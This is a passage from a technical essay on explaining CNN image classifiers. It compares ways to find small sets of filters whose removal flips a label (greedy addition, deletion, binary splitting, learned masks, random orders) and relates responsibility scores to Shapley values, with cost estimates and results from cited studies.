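is the part of the joint effect that single removals miss. It is zero when contributions simply add up. In the two-filter ear example it is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1, measured on the unit's output. Testing every pair in VGG16's last layer takes 13 seconds per image, so a study of a few thousand images is practical. It would still miss larger groups, such as five filters of which any one is enough to keep the label.

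### The case for single-filter effects

Single-filter effects are easier to define than responsibility. Once a researcher has chosen the replacement value and the output to measure, each effect is the difference in that output between two runs. The researcher does not have to choose between definitions of actual causation or prove that no smaller contingency exists.

Methods that score filters one at a time also record how much the output changes. *SUNY* criticises responsibility for counting causes while ignoring the size of the change, and the criticism is fair. Two filters that don't flip the label alone get the same responsibility if their smallest contingencies are the same size, even when removing one erases most of the label's lead and removing the other barely changes it.

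There is also some evidence that the results are reproducible. In *Causal Analysis for Robust Interpretability of Neural Networks*, Ahmad, Bereux and colleagues (2023) weaken or cut the outgoing connections of one unit or filter at a time and measure how the outputs change over many images. They keep the units and filters whose effect is significant at the 5% level. In 1,000 runs with connections weakened to between about 1% and 50% of their normal strength, 98% to 100% of the important units and filters appeared every time.

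This is good evidence that the selection doesn't depend on the exact strength of the intervention. However, the evidence concerns averages over images, and *CausAdv* found much less agreement between the top filters of individual images. Reproducible scores can also miss filters that have backups, because a filter with a perfect backup will have an effect of zero in every run.

The single-filter effect measures what would change if one filter alone were missing. It is the right measure when a filter might fail by itself or an engineer wants to delete exactly one, but not when the engineer wants to delete every filter with a low score. A program that prunes both a and b because each has zero effect removes the network's only ear detectors. Measuring the effects again after each deletion avoids this mistake, because b's effect rises from 0 to 1 once a is gone.

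## Building one small flipping set

A program can build a flipping set by repeatedly removing one filter and measuring the others again until the label changes. If the resulting set is subset-minimal and has m filters, each of them has responsibility at least 1/m. Several procedures of this kind exist, and for a layer of 512 filters they take between about 40 and a few thousand evaluations, which is under a second at 10,000 evaluations a second. None is guaranteed to find the smallest set.

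### Removing filters until the label flips

Greedy addition repeatedly removes the filter whose removal weakens the prediction most, rescoring the remaining filters each time. Here "lead" means how far the predicted class scores above the next-highest class.

```
removed = empty set
while removing `removed` keeps the label:
    for each filter f not in removed:
        run the network without removed and f
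        record the lead
    add the filter that left the smallest lead
```

The first step tests 512 filters, the second 511, the third 510 and the fourth 509. Four steps therefore take 2,042 evaluations, and ten take 5,075.

Ranked prefixes skip the re-scoring. The program scores the filters once and then removes them in that order.

```
score each filter by removing it alone
sort the filters, largest effect first
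removed = the first filter
while removing `removed` keeps the label:
    add the next filter in the order
```

Building one small flipping set takes 512 evaluations for the scores, plus one for each filter after the first, so a set of four takes 515. Estimating the scores from gradients would reduce the total to a few evaluations.

The dalmatian example shows the benefit of re-scoring after each removal. With ranked prefixes, B is removed first, then A, then C, and the label flips only after all three are gone. Greedy addition also starts with B. But with B gone, "cow" is the nearer rival, so the second round picks C and the search ends with {B, C}, the smallest set that flips the label.

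Both procedures stop only after a run in which the label changed, so the set they return is certain to flip the label, but it may include filters that aren't needed. In a network like the one that encodes guards and corridors, removing a filter posts a guard at its junction, and the label flips once guards watch every corridor. Suppose a hall H has corridors to four junctions, J, K, L and M, each of which also has two dead-end corridors. A guard at H watches four corridors and a guard at J only three, so greedy addition removes H first. It then removes J, K, L and M to cover the dead ends. Those four guards also watch the corridors to H, so removing H was unnecessary.

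### Restoring the unnecessary filters

Deletion works in the opposite direction. It starts from a flipping set and puts back every filter that the flip doesn't depend on. (The name refers to deleting filters from the set, which means restoring them to the network.)

```
removed = any flipping set
for each filter f in removed:
    run the network without removed, but with f restored
    if the label still flips, take f out of removed
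```

In the guards example, five evaluations are enough to discard H. The starting set can also be the whole layer, if removing it flips the label, and deletion then takes 512 evaluations. *On Efficiently Explaining Graph-Based Classifiers* (2021) credits the procedure to a 1991 paper by Chinneck and Dravnieks and uses it to find which inputs determine a classifier's decision.

On a monotone image, deletion always returns a subset-minimal set. The program keeps a filter f only if the current set without f doesn't flip the label. The final set without f is a subset of that set, so by monotonicity it doesn't flip the label either. The basic method that Hadad and colleagues use for circuits has the same guarantee.

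Without monotonicity, the argument fails, and deletion can return a set that isn't minimal. In the cat-and-dog network, removing a, b and f together flips the label. If deletion tries f first, it keeps f, because removing only a and b leaves the label as "cat". It then keeps a, discards b, and returns {a, f}, even though removing a alone flips the label.

A second pass would drop f from the set, since restoring f to the network now leaves the label flipped. Repeating the passes until one changes nothing takes at most 131,328 evaluations for 512 filters, or 13 seconds. Even then, the procedure guarantees only that no single filter can be dropped. Hadad and colleagues give a toy circuit in which one part carries the right answer and two others carry identical signals that cancel. Removing either of the two breaks the output, but removing both leaves it correct, so testing one part at a time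 does not reveal that the pair can be dropped.

Testing every subset of a small set avoids this problem, because it requires no assumptions about the network.

### Binary splitting

Deletion spends most of its evaluations restoring filters one by one that it could have restored together. Binary splitting restores them in blocks.

```
needed = empty set
candidates = f1, f2, ..., f512
while removing `needed` alone keeps the label:
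    by repeated halving, find the first fi such that
        removing needed and f1 ... fi flips the label
    add fi to needed
    drop fi and everything after it from candidates
```

The first evaluation restores f257 to f512 together. If the label still flips, that one test rules out 256 filters. Finding each filter takes at most nine evaluations, plus one to check whether the set is complete, so a set of four takes up to 40 evaluations and a set of ten up to 100. Deletion from the whole layer takes fewer evaluations only if the final set has more than about 50 filters.

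On a monotone image, this gives the same set as deletion from f512 down to f1, so the same guarantee holds. On other images, the program still ends with a flipping set because it tests the set before stopping, but the set may include unnecessary filters.

| Procedure, 512 filters | Evaluations for a set of 4 | For a set of 10 | Result on a monotone image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy addition | 2,042 | 5,075 | a flipping set |
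| Ranked prefixes | 515 | 521 | a flipping set |
| Deletion from the whole layer | 512 | 512 | a subset-minimal flipping set |
| Binary splitting | up to 40 | up to 100 | a subset-minimal flipping set |

The procedures that use the fewest evaluations have the better guarantee, but they don't necessarily find smaller sets. Binary splitting returns a subset-minimal set that depends on the order of the filters and can be much larger than the smallest one. A sensible combination is to find a small set by greedy addition and then use a few more evaluations to delete filters it doesn't need.

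If the search stops after finding one necessary part, it is the nine-evaluation search for a quasi-minimal circuit. Hadad and colleagues compared this kind of binary search with deletion and with their hitting-set method. The binary search was fastest but left the largest circuits. Deletion took longer and left smaller ones, and the hitting-set method was slowest but produced circuits closest to the minimum size.

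QuickXplain, a recursive divide-and-conquer method, finds a minimal subset with any monotone property. *Understanding the QuickXPlain Algorithm* (2020) describes a version with a "background", a group of elements that every test includes. To score a chosen filter f, the program uses f as the background, so every run removes it, and looks for a minimal set X of other filters whose removal along with f flips the label. If removing X alone keeps the label, then on a monotone image X is a contingency, and f has responsibility at least 1/(1 + the size of X). If removing X alone flips the label, f was not needed, and the search has to start again in another order. For the useless filter D in the four-filter layer, this would happen in every order, so the search would never end.

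Listing every subset-minimal set and reading off the scores doesn't avoid the computational difficulty. *On Efficiently Explaining Graph-Based Classifiers* notes that finding one minimal set for a monotone function takes polynomial time, but that there is evidence that no method can list them all with only polynomial time between one set and the next.

### When greedy addition has a guarantee

Let F(S) be the fall in the lead over one rival when the program removes the filters in S, counted only up to the fall that flips the label. F is non-decreasing if removing more filters never makes the fall smaller. It is submodular if a filter's extra effect never grows as other filters go. In symbols, for any set S inside a larger set T and any filter i outside T,

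**F(S ∪ {i}) − F(S) ≥ F(T ∪ {i}) − F(T)**.

In the guards network, the corresponding F is the number of corridors watched, and it has both properties. A guard at J adds three watched corridors at the start, but only two once H has a guard.

If F is non-decreasing and submodular, greedy addition has two bounds. The older one applies when the number of removals is fixed. After k steps, the greedy set achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the largest fall that any k filters could produce. *Submodularity In Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) points out that the bound is better for small k. It is trivially 100% for one filter, and 75% for two.

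A flipping set calls for the other bound, since here the fall is fixed and the number of filters is what we want to minimise. Laurence Wolsey proved it in 1982. As *Submodular Cost Submodular Cover with an Approximate Oracle* (2019) states it, the greedy set is at most

**1 + ln(α/β)**

times as large as the smallest one, where α is the largest fall from any single filter and β is the smallest non-zero extra fall that any filter offers at any step. In the guards example α is 4 and β is 1, so the greedy set can be at most 2.4 times too large. It was 5 filters against 4.

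For a trained layer, the bound would often be loose. If the strongest filter lowers the lead by 2 points and the smallest further drop at any step is 0.01, the factor is 6.3, and finding a greedy set of 12 filters proves only that the smallest set has at least two. A better method wouldn't improve the general bound much. In *set cover*, which is equivalent to the hitting set problem, the factor is about the logarithm of the number of items to cover, and according to *Lower Bound on the Greedy Approximation Ratio for Adaptive Submodular Cover* (2024), no polynomial-time method does appreciably better unless P = NP.

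A weaker condition than submodularity still gives something. F has submodularity ratio γ if, for every set L of removed filters and every further set S up to a given size,

**γ · (F(L ∪ S) − F(L)) ≤ the sum over i in S of (F(L ∪ {i}) − F(L))**.

So the separate effects of the filters in S must add up to at least γ times their joint effect. When γ is 1 for all sets, F is submodular. Otherwise the 63% becomes 1 − e^(−γ), which is 39% when γ is 0.5 and 10% when γ is 0.1.

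*Data-Efficient Structured Pruning via Submodular Optimization* (El Halabi, Srinivas and Lacoste-Julien, 2022) proves that this weaker condition holds for a real task: choosing which channels of a convolutional layer to keep so that the input to the next layer changes as little as possible over a sample of images. The method also adjusts the next layer's weights to make up for the missing channels. With enough images γ should be above zero, although computing the paper's lower bound on it is NP-hard. The paper also describes a faster variant of greedy that tests only a random sample of the candidates at each step. With a loss of 0.1 in the guarantee, this variant would take about 1,200 evaluations for 512 filters, regardless of how many it removes.

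Their proof relies on a squared error and on the adjusted weights, and we use neither when we zero a channel and check for a flip. Whether the fall in the lead is submodular depends on how the layers above use the channels. A unit that needs *all* of several filters, like the corridor units, switches off at the first removal, and further removals add nothing, so the effect diminishes as submodularity requires. If a unit needs *any* of several filters, it stays on until the last one is removed, and the effect grows instead. Removing filters that support a rival class raises the lead, so F is no longer non-decreasing and the bounds fail in that case too.

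In ResNet-50's last layer, each filter contributes a fixed amount to the lead over a rival class, so re-scoring the filters never changes their order. For a single rival, greedy addition is therefore equivalent to sorting the filters by contribution, and it finds the smallest flipping set for that rival.

### A pair that greedy addition misses

Suppose the label flips once the lead has fallen by 10. Filters P, Q, R and S each lower it by 3, whatever else is missing. A and B each lower it by 1 alone but by 11 together. Two backup filters would behave like this if the lead included the term

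**a + b + 9 · (ReLU(a + b) − ReLU(a + b − 1))**,

where a and b are 1 when the filters are present. The bracket is 1 as long as either is there.

| Step | Fall if P, Q, R or S goes next | Fall if A or B goes next | Greedy addition removes | Total fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | P | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Q | 6 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | R | 9 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | S | 12, label flips |

Greedy addition returns {P, Q, R, S}. Deletion can't shrink it, since any three of the four lower the lead by only 9. The set is subset-minimal but twice the size of the smallest flipping set, {A, B}.

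Monotonicity alone offers no protection here, because the network in this example is monotone but not submodular. A and B each have an effect of 1 when removed separately, but a joint effect of 11 when removed together. γ is therefore 2/11, and the guarantee for two removals shrinks to 17% of the best possible fall.

The greedy set gives correct scores for its own members. P, Q, R and S belong to no smaller subset-minimal set, so each has responsibility 1/4. But the greedy set omits A and B, which have the highest responsibility in the layer, 1/2.

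If deletion starts from all six filters instead, the result depends on the order in which the program tries to restore them. If it tries P, Q, R and S first, it restores all four and ends with {A, B}. If it starts with A and B, which look least important because they have the smallest single-filter effects, it restores both and ends with {P, Q, R, S}. The natural order gives the larger set here, which is a reason to run deletion in many random orders.

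The gap can also be arbitrarily large. If the four filters are replaced by a hundred that contribute 0.1 each, and A and B each contribute 0.05 alone, greedy addition removes a hundred filters when two would be enough.

The 13-second sweep through all the pairs would certainly find {A, B}, but it wouldn't help with larger groups of backups, such as the five ear filters.

### Learned masks

A different approach turns the choice of filters into a problem that gradients can solve. Each channel already has a gate in the gradient estimates, 1 for present and 0 for removed. A learned mask lets the gate g(i) take any value in between, so that a program can adjust all the gates together in small steps. It minimises something like

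**the lead that remains + λ · the sum over all filters of (1 − g(i))**,

where the remaining lead counts as zero once the label has flipped. The second term is a penalty on removals, and the weight λ sets how strong it is. At the end the program rounds each gate to 0 or 1 and runs the network once more to see whether the rounded set really flips the label.

Each step takes a forward and a backward pass, which is about as much computation as three evaluations. Five hundred steps are therefore equivalent to about 1,500 evaluations, regardless of the number of filters. Four steps of greedy addition over all 41,184 filters of ConvNeXt-Tiny would take about 165,000 evaluations.

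Rounding is the weak point. Suppose 20 filters contribute 1 point each and the label flips when their total falls by 8. Removing eight filters completely and turning all 20 gates down to 0.6 both flip the label, with the same penalty of 8λ. If the program chooses the second option, rounding sets every gate back to 1 and no filters are removed.

Learned masks can fail in the same way as greedy addition. In the example with P, Q, R and S, the slope of the lead is 3 for each of those filters' gates. It is only 1 for the gates of A and B, because the backup term is flat as long as A and B are both nearly fully present. With λ between 1 and 3, turning down P, Q, R and S therefore improves the objective, but turning down A or B doesn't.

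Tariq, Zia and Ghafoor (2025), in *Towards Counterfactual and Contrastive Explainability and Transparency of DCNN Image Classifiers*, trained masks for the 512 filters of VGG16's last convolutional layer. Their masks look for a small set of filters to *keep*, so the penalty is on the filters that stay. They also don't optimise a mask afresh for each image. For a given class they train one extra layer that reads the 512 channel averages and outputs 512 gates, and afterwards a new image takes a single run. The training combines three terms:

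- a loss that pushes the masked network towards the chosen class,
- λ times the sum of the gates,
- a reward for a high score of the chosen class, so that the surviving filters are ones that contribute a lot to it.

Gates below 0.5 become zero during training, and at the end every gate becomes exactly 0 or 1.

The network classifies photographs of birds, with 69.5% accuracy on the test images. In one example it recognises a red-winged blackbird with 99.9% confidence, and with only 13 of the 512 filters left it is still 99.8% confident. Raising λ makes the kept sets smaller, at some loss:

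| λ | Filters kept, on average | Test images given the chosen class | Loss for the chosen class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.9 | 99.3% | 0.34 |
| 2 | 16.0 | 99.1% | 0.57 |
| 4 | 11.4 | 98.1% | 0.97 |

These numbers are less impressive because Tariq and colleagues describe them as averages for classifying all the images in the dataset as red-winged blackbirds, whatever the species. Apparently a mask can make the network classify nearly any bird as a red-winged blackbird by switching off about 495 filters. From the remaining filters, we would then learn more about what the class responds to than about how the network recognised a particular photograph.

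A better test for our purposes is to remove the selected filters and leave the rest. For each of five species, Tariq and colleagues collected the filters that the masks had kept across its test images, disabled them, and measured recall, the share of that species' images that the network still labels correctly.

| Species | Filters disabled | Recall before | Recall with random filters disabled | Recall with selected filters disabled |
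|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red-winged blackbird | 31 | 93.3% | 93.3% | 30.0% |
| Bronzed cowbird | 43 | 73.3% | 73.3% | 3.3% |
| American redstart | 33 | 80.0% | 76.7% | 23.3% |
| Nelson's sharp-tailed sparrow | 44 | 53.3% | 56.7% | 0.0% |
| Myrtle warbler | 37 | 53.3% | 40.0% | 6.7% |

Accuracy over all species fell by no more than 3.5 points, so the selected filters matter mostly to their own species. For red-winged blackbirds, the number of correctly classified test images fell from 28 to 9 out of 30. The 31 filters are therefore a flipping set for at least 19 images, and in each of those some filter has a responsibility of at least 1/31.

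That is a weak bound, and it would be easy to improve. Running deletion on the set would take 31 more evaluations per image. Sorting the filters by their contributions would be even better, because Tariq and colleagues had replaced VGG16's three fully connected layers with an average over each channel and a single layer of weights. The contributions add up in such a network, so sorting gives the exact smallest flipping set for every image. Comparing that set with the 31 filters would show how many more filters the masks keep than they need, but Tariq and colleagues don't report this comparison.

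They also train a second kind of mask, which raises the output of a few "minimum incorrect" filters until the network switches to a chosen class. For one misclassified photograph, raising 13 filters moved the prediction from "Myrtle warbler" to "red-winged blackbird" with 91% probability. Because no filters are removed, the raised filters don't form a flipping set and have no bearing on responsibility scores. *Faithful Counterfactual Visual Explanations (FCVE)* (Khan, Tariq and colleagues, 2024) uses both kinds of filter to generate pictures of what the change would look like.

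### Sparse circuits and the value of re-scoring

Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022), in *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs*, look for a small part of a network that reproduces the output of one filter. They remove kernels, the slices of a filter that each read one channel of the layer below. Filter 56 in the third convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, has 12,864 kernels in the layers leading up to it. They kept only 13 of these kernels, and the filter's responses to 2,000 images still correlated highly with the original ones. There are about 4 × 10^43 ways to choose 13 kernels out of 12,864, too many to test, so they had to rank the kernels.

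Their experiment also tests how much re-scoring helps in trained networks, which the toy examples can't show. Two of their criteria use gradients to score every kernel once and keep the highest-scoring ones, as with ranked prefixes. The third, FORCE, removes kernels over several rounds, re-scoring those that remain after each round. Across 60 filters in each of several networks, the three did about equally well. One of the single-pass criteria did slightly better in some cases, and Hamblin and colleagues used it for the rest of their work.

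I think that result is only weak evidence about flipping sets. Correlation over 2,000 images is a lenient measure, and a method that chooses which filters to keep avoids the problem with A and B, where each filter looks useless until the other is removed. Still, the result suggests that re-scoring helps less in practice than the dalmatian example implies.

### A comparison with exhaustive search

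Measuring how good a heuristic is requires cases small enough to solve exactly. Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues (2026) make such a comparison in *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality*, though for obstacles instead of filters. They collected 32 runs in which a neural network steered a simulated car along a track with obstacles and crashed. The task is to find the smallest set of obstacles that still produces the same crash, into the same obstacle, when the program removes the others. These are sufficient sets, so the matching problem for a convolutional network is which filters to keep.

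Exhaustive search tries every subset of the obstacles that the car's sensor picked up. The alternative uses responsibility as a guide:

1. Remove random groups of obstacles, 200 times for example, and note which removals change the crash.
2. Discard every group that contains a smaller one on the list. An obstacle's estimated responsibility is one divided by the size of the smallest remaining group that contains it.
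3. Rank the obstacles by this estimate and put them back on an empty track in that order until the original crash returns.
4. As an option, search all subsets of the result for the smallest one that works.

The medians for 200 random removals were:

| Obstacles on the track | Exhaustive: set size | Exhaustive: runs | Guided, steps 1–3: set size | Guided, steps 1–3: runs | Guided, all steps: set size | Guided, all steps: runs |
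|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 64 | 5 | 205 | 2 | 237 |
| 9 | 2.5 | 192 | 6 | 206 | 2.5 | 342 |
| 12 | 3 | 1,024 | 7 | 207 | 3 | 335 |
| 15 | 3 | 1,152 | 7.5 | 207 | 3 | 399 |

Without the last step, the ranking returned sets more than twice as large as necessary. Elimelech and colleagues report that with it, the guided search found the smallest set in every case, though it isn't guaranteed to. They conclude that the guided search also needs fewer runs than exhaustive search, which is true for 12 and 15 obstacles. But it needed nearly four times as many runs for 6 obstacles, and it also needed more for 9 unless they cut the random removals to 100.

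Using fewer random removals can make the last step of the search longer. With 100 random removals and 15 obstacles, the full guided search took 1,261 runs, more than exhaustive search. The estimates were poorer, so the ranked list had to include about nine or ten obstacles before the crash came back. Each extra obstacle doubles the number of subsets in the last step, so a list of seven has 128 subsets and a list of ten has 1,024.

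The same arithmetic limits the method for filters. If ranked prefixes flip the label after ten filters, searching all subsets of those ten takes a tenth of a second and is well worth doing. If they need 30, the search takes 30 hours per image, and only deletion, with its 30 evaluations, is practical.

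## Estimating scores by sampling

A small flipping set gives scores only to its own members. If greedy addition returns four filters from a layer of 512, the other 508 have no estimate, and some of them may have higher scores than the four, as A and B did when greedy addition picked P, Q, R and S. Repeating the search with random choices can estimate scores for the rest.

### Random subsets

The simplest version removes a random set of filters, checks the label and repeats. The size of the set is hard to choose. If three particular filters form a flipping set, a random set of 51 of the 512 filters contains all three with probability (51 × 50 × 49) / (512 × 511 × 510), or about once in 1,070 draws. A random set of 256 contains them about once in 8 draws.

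But with half the layer gone, the label can flip for many other reasons. In *Neuron Shapley*, Ghorbani and Zou (2020) removed filters at random from all layers of Inception-v3, an image classifier with about 17,000 filters, and removing around 10% of them was enough to break it. A flip with 256 filters removed is therefore almost no evidence about the three. Drawing sets of exactly three avoids this problem, but each draw then has a 1 in 22 million chance of being the right triple.

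Elimelech and colleagues could use random groups directly because their tracks had at most 15 obstacles, so many of the groups were already small. In a wide layer, a random set is useful only as a starting point for shrinking.

### Random orders

A better method removes the filters one at a time in a shuffled order until the label flips, then drops from the removed set any filter that isn't needed for the flip.

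```
best[f] = 0 for every filter f
repeat:
    shuffle the filters
    removed = empty set
    while removing `removed` keeps the label:
        add the next filter in the order
    shrink removed by deletion
    for each f in removed:
        best[f] = max(best[f], 1 / size of removed)
```

This assumes that removing the whole layer flips the label. If the shrunken set is subset-minimal and has m filters, each of them has responsibility at least 1/m. Keeping the highest value for each filter over many orders can raise this lower bound but never push it above the true score. An average could fall as more orders are added, because it includes the values from larger sets.

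Shrinking a set keeps unneeded filters, such as D in {C, D}, from getting credit. Deletion removes these filters on monotone images, but on other images the program has to test all the proper subsets first.

In the four-filter layer, the set found depends only on the order of A, B and C. If C is the last of the three, the label flips when the second of A and B is removed, and the result is {A, B}. Otherwise the result is {C}. A third of all orders therefore give {A, B}, and the probability that none of ten random orders gives it is only 1.7%.

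Random orders also do well at finding the backup pair A and B, which greedy addition never finds in the example with P, Q, R and S. Any three of those four filters plus one of the pair also lower the lead by 10 and flip the label, so an order returns {A, B} only if both are among its first four filters. This happens in 6 of the 15 possible pairs of positions, or 40% of orders. With a hundred weak filters instead of four, about 98% of orders find the pair, since both of its filters only have to be removed before all hundred weak ones are.

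Sampling can miss weak filters when strong ones are present, though. Suppose ten filters each flip the label alone, and five ear filters flip it only together. Sampling finds the five only in orders where all of them come before any of the ten, which is one order in 3,003. In this example, the program can leave the ten in the network once it has found them, because each already has its score of 1 and belongs to no larger subset-minimal set.

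A program can also favour one filter by removing it first in every order and trying to restore it last. For A in the four-filter layer, this raises the success rate from a third to a half, but it requires a separate series of runs for each filter.

Suppose that in a layer of 512 filters the label usually flips after about 51 random removals. One order then takes roughly 100 evaluations, half of them to shrink the set of removed filters. All three filters of a given flipping triple would be among the first 51 removed about once in 1,070 orders, or every 11 seconds at 10,000 evaluations a second. The sweep through all triples takes 37 minutes. For a given set of five, the expected wait is about 20 minutes, while the sweep takes up to 11 months. Unlike the sweep, sampling random orders can't prove that no smaller set exists.

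Some evidence from fault diagnosis suggests that this kind of search works in practice. *Approximate Model-Based Diagnosis Using Greedy Stochastic Search* (2014) tests SAFARI, a randomised search for small diagnoses, which are sets of suspected faults. On each test system where a deterministic algorithm could find the true minimum, SAFARI failed to find any smallest diagnosis for at most 13.55% of the observations. Those systems were logical models of devices, so the failure rate for filters could be quite different.

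### The Shapley value

Shuffled orders are better known as a way to compute the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide a group's winnings among its members. Let V(S) be some measure of the network's output when only the filters in S are present. A filter's Shapley value is the change in V that its removal causes, averaged over all the orders in which one could remove the filters. For n filters,

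**φ(i) = the sum over all sets S without i of |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × (V(S ∪ {i}) − V(S))**,

where |S| is the number of filters in S. The factor in front is the share of orders in which exactly the filters in S are still present after i goes. The values of all the filters add up to the difference between the full network's output and the output with every filter removed.

Ghorbani and Zou chose this formula because it is the only way to divide the total that meets three conditions. A filter that never changes V gets zero, two interchangeable filters get the same value, and a filter's value for the sum of two measures is the sum of its values for each measure.

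To compare the Shapley value with responsibility, let V be 1 while the label stays and 0 once it flips. On a monotone image, exactly one filter in each removal order flips the label, and a filter's Shapley value is the share of orders in which it does so. In the four-filter layer, the Shapley values are 2/3 for C, 1/6 each for A and B, and 0 for D, while the responsibilities were 1 for C, 1/2 each for A and B, and 0 for D. A program that samples random orders can estimate Shapley values and bound responsibilities in the same run. For each order, it credits the filter that flips the label toward the Shapley value and every filter in the shrunken set toward the responsibility bound.

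A filter's responsibility and its Shapley value can differ greatly. Suppose filter h flips the label together with any one of fifty other filters, and there are no other subset-minimal sets. All 51 filters then have responsibility 1/2. In a random ordering of these 51 filters, h is the one that flips the label unless it comes first, so its Shapley value is 50/51, while each of the others has a Shapley value of 1/2,550.

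*Model Explanations via the Axiomatic Causal Lens* (2021) uses real data in an example about a model's decision on one person in a dataset of adults' incomes. Four of the person's features scored as follows. The middle column is the Holler–Packel index, the number of minimal sets that contain a feature.

| Feature | Responsibility | Minimal sets containing it | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education | 0.5 | 4 | 0.226 |
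| Capital gain | 0.5 | 3 | 0.209 |
| Relationship | 0.5 | 1 | 0.059 |
| Occupation | 0.33 | 1 | 0.009 |

Responsibility gives education and relationship the same score, while the Shapley value makes education almost four times as important. Counting the minimal sets that contain each feature also gives the two different scores. *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations* (2023) uses the same count for minimal sufficient sets and proves that it is the only score satisfying a short list of conditions, including that a feature in more of these sets must score higher. A program that samples random orders could count the distinct sets it finds, but this would give only a lower bound on the true count.

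Shapley values can also be negative, so unlike responsibility scores, they can show that a filter works against the prediction. In the cat-and-dog network, a gets 5/6 and f gets 1/3, but b gets −1/6 because removing it can turn "dog" back into "cat".

### How many orders are enough

A layer of 512 filters has 512! orders, so a program has to sample. Since the Shapley value is an average, standard statistics give the error. Maleki, Tran-Thanh and colleagues (2013), in *Bounding the Estimation Error of Sampling-based Shapley Value Approximation*, derive bounds that hold for any finite number of orders. If a filter's effects span a range r, the estimate is within ε of the true value with probability at least 1 − δ after

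**m = ln(2/δ) · r² / (2ε²)**

orders. On a monotone image with the label as the outcome, r is 1. An error of at most 0.01 with 95% confidence then takes 18,445 orders. Nine evaluations per order are enough to find the filter that flips the label by halving, so this takes about 17 seconds.

The same order can be used for every filter, but the confidence applies to each filter separately. To cover all filters at once, *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value* (2019) adds up the chances of error, which here means replacing 2/δ with 2n/δ. For 512 filters, this raises the number of orders to about 50,000.

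An error of 0.01 is still large, because the values in the layer add up to 1 and the average filter's value is only about 0.002. Reducing the error to 0.001 takes a hundred times as many orders, or 1.8 million for a single filter. Maleki and colleagues' other bound, σ²/(δε²), helps when the variance σ² of the effects is known. For a filter that flips the label in one order out of 512, the variance is about 0.002, and 39,000 orders are enough to achieve the same error of 0.001.

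No such formula exists for the responsibility estimate, because it depends on the smallest set found rather than an average. If a filter's smallest set turns up in one order in 1,000, sampling 3,000 orders will find it with 95% probability. But we don't know how often it turns up until we have found it, and a long run without improvement could mean that the bound is exact or that the better set is very rare.

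### Neuron Shapley

Ghorbani and Zou estimated Shapley values for all 17,216 filters of Inception-v3. Their V is the network's accuracy on a random batch of 128 images, so the values measure a filter's importance over a dataset. They removed a filter by replacing its output with the average of that output over many images. They reduced the computation in two ways.

Truncation stops removing filters in a given order once the accuracy falls below a threshold, and counts the effect of every later removal as zero. Removing about a tenth of the filters breaks the network, so truncation skips more than 90% of the runs.

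The bandit method, named after the problem of choosing among slot machines, is used to find the 100 filters with the highest values. It keeps a confidence interval for each filter's value to determine which filters need more samples. A filter whose interval lies clearly above or below the 100th-highest value needs no more. On SqueezeNet, a smaller network with 2,976 filters, the method used 8.7% as many samples as plain sampling, and the two methods' rankings had a correlation of 0.988.

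Even so, the run on Inception-v3 took 21 hours on 100 machines. Ghorbani and Zou give its total as about 4.5 × 10^7 forward passes, which is hard to reconcile with their other numbers. They sampled 3,000 orders, most with fewer than 1,500 removals, which comes to about 4.5 million batches, or 576 million single images.

The values turned out to be concentrated in a few filters:

| Filters removed from Inception-v3 | Accuracy |
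|---|---|
| none | 74% |
| 10 with the highest Shapley values | 38% |
| 20 with the highest Shapley values | 8% |
| 20 at random | unchanged |

Removing the top 30 filters reduced the network to guessing. Removing 20 lowered accuracy by 66 points, so those 20 are a flipping set for at least 66% of the test images. In each of these images, some filter has a responsibility of at least 1/20, for this kind of removal and with switches in every layer.

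For a single class, Ghorbani and Zou compared the Shapley ranking with simpler rankings, including one based on the effect of removing each filter alone. Removing the top Shapley filters lowered accuracy on that class more than removing the top filters from the simpler rankings. They also compared the Shapley ranking with conductance, a gradient-based score that needs about as much computation. For the class "carousel", removing the top 10 filters reduced accuracy to 20% with the Shapley ranking and to 64% with conductance.

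In another experiment, they trained a second SqueezeNet while randomly switching off half its filters at each step, which should force the filters to back each other up. This network withstood the removal of its top filters better, but losing the top 30 still ruined it. So training for redundancy doesn't guarantee that every flipping set is large.

### SUNY and the size of the effect

*SUNY* samples Shapley values for one image and one layer, with the predicted class's probability as the outcome. It measures two things for a set of filters: the fraction of the probability lost when the set is removed (necessity), and the fraction left when everything else is removed (sufficiency). Its program works in three steps:

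1. Measure each filter alone, once by removing only that filter and once by keeping only that filter.
2. Select the filters that score relatively high on necessity, and separately those that score high on sufficiency. Give all the others a value of zero.
3. Sample Shapley values among the selected filters, and use them as weights to combine the channels into a heat map of the image.

*SUNY* preselects filters because it treats the number of possible subsets as the main obstacle to computing Shapley values. But this preselection can discard filters that back each other up before the sampling starts. In the earlier example of two ear filters, a and b, removing either alone has no effect, so both get a necessity value of zero. The sufficiency test would detect them, because a alone keeps the output at 1. It would miss A and B in the four-filter layer, since neither keeps the label without C.

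*SUNY* tests its heat maps by erasing the highlighted pixels first (deletion, where the probability should fall quickly and a low score is better) or by adding them first (insertion, where a high score is better). One of its rivals is CexCNN, Debbi's method that weights filters by responsibility. Another is Grad-CAM, which gets its weights from a single backward pass. The results on ImageNet were:

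| Method | VGG16: deletion | VGG16: insertion | ResNet-50: deletion | ResNet-50: insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CexCNN | 0.116 | 0.603 | 0.189 | 0.644 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.110 | 0.611 | 0.180 | 0.689 |
| *SUNY*, with filters | 0.102 | 0.639 | 0.143 | 0.696 |

CexCNN comes last in every column, behind a method that takes almost no computation. That is a poor result for responsibility as a source of heat-map weights, but the differences are small on VGG16, and the test evaluates pixels rather than filters. Chockler and colleagues also dispute the deletion measure. If a photograph of a starfish has four separate regions that are each enough for the label, the label's probability falls slowly as pixels are deleted, even if the map marks all four correctly.

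*SUNY* criticizes responsibility for ignoring the size of an effect. The criticism is fair for heat maps, because hundreds of channels can share the same few weights.

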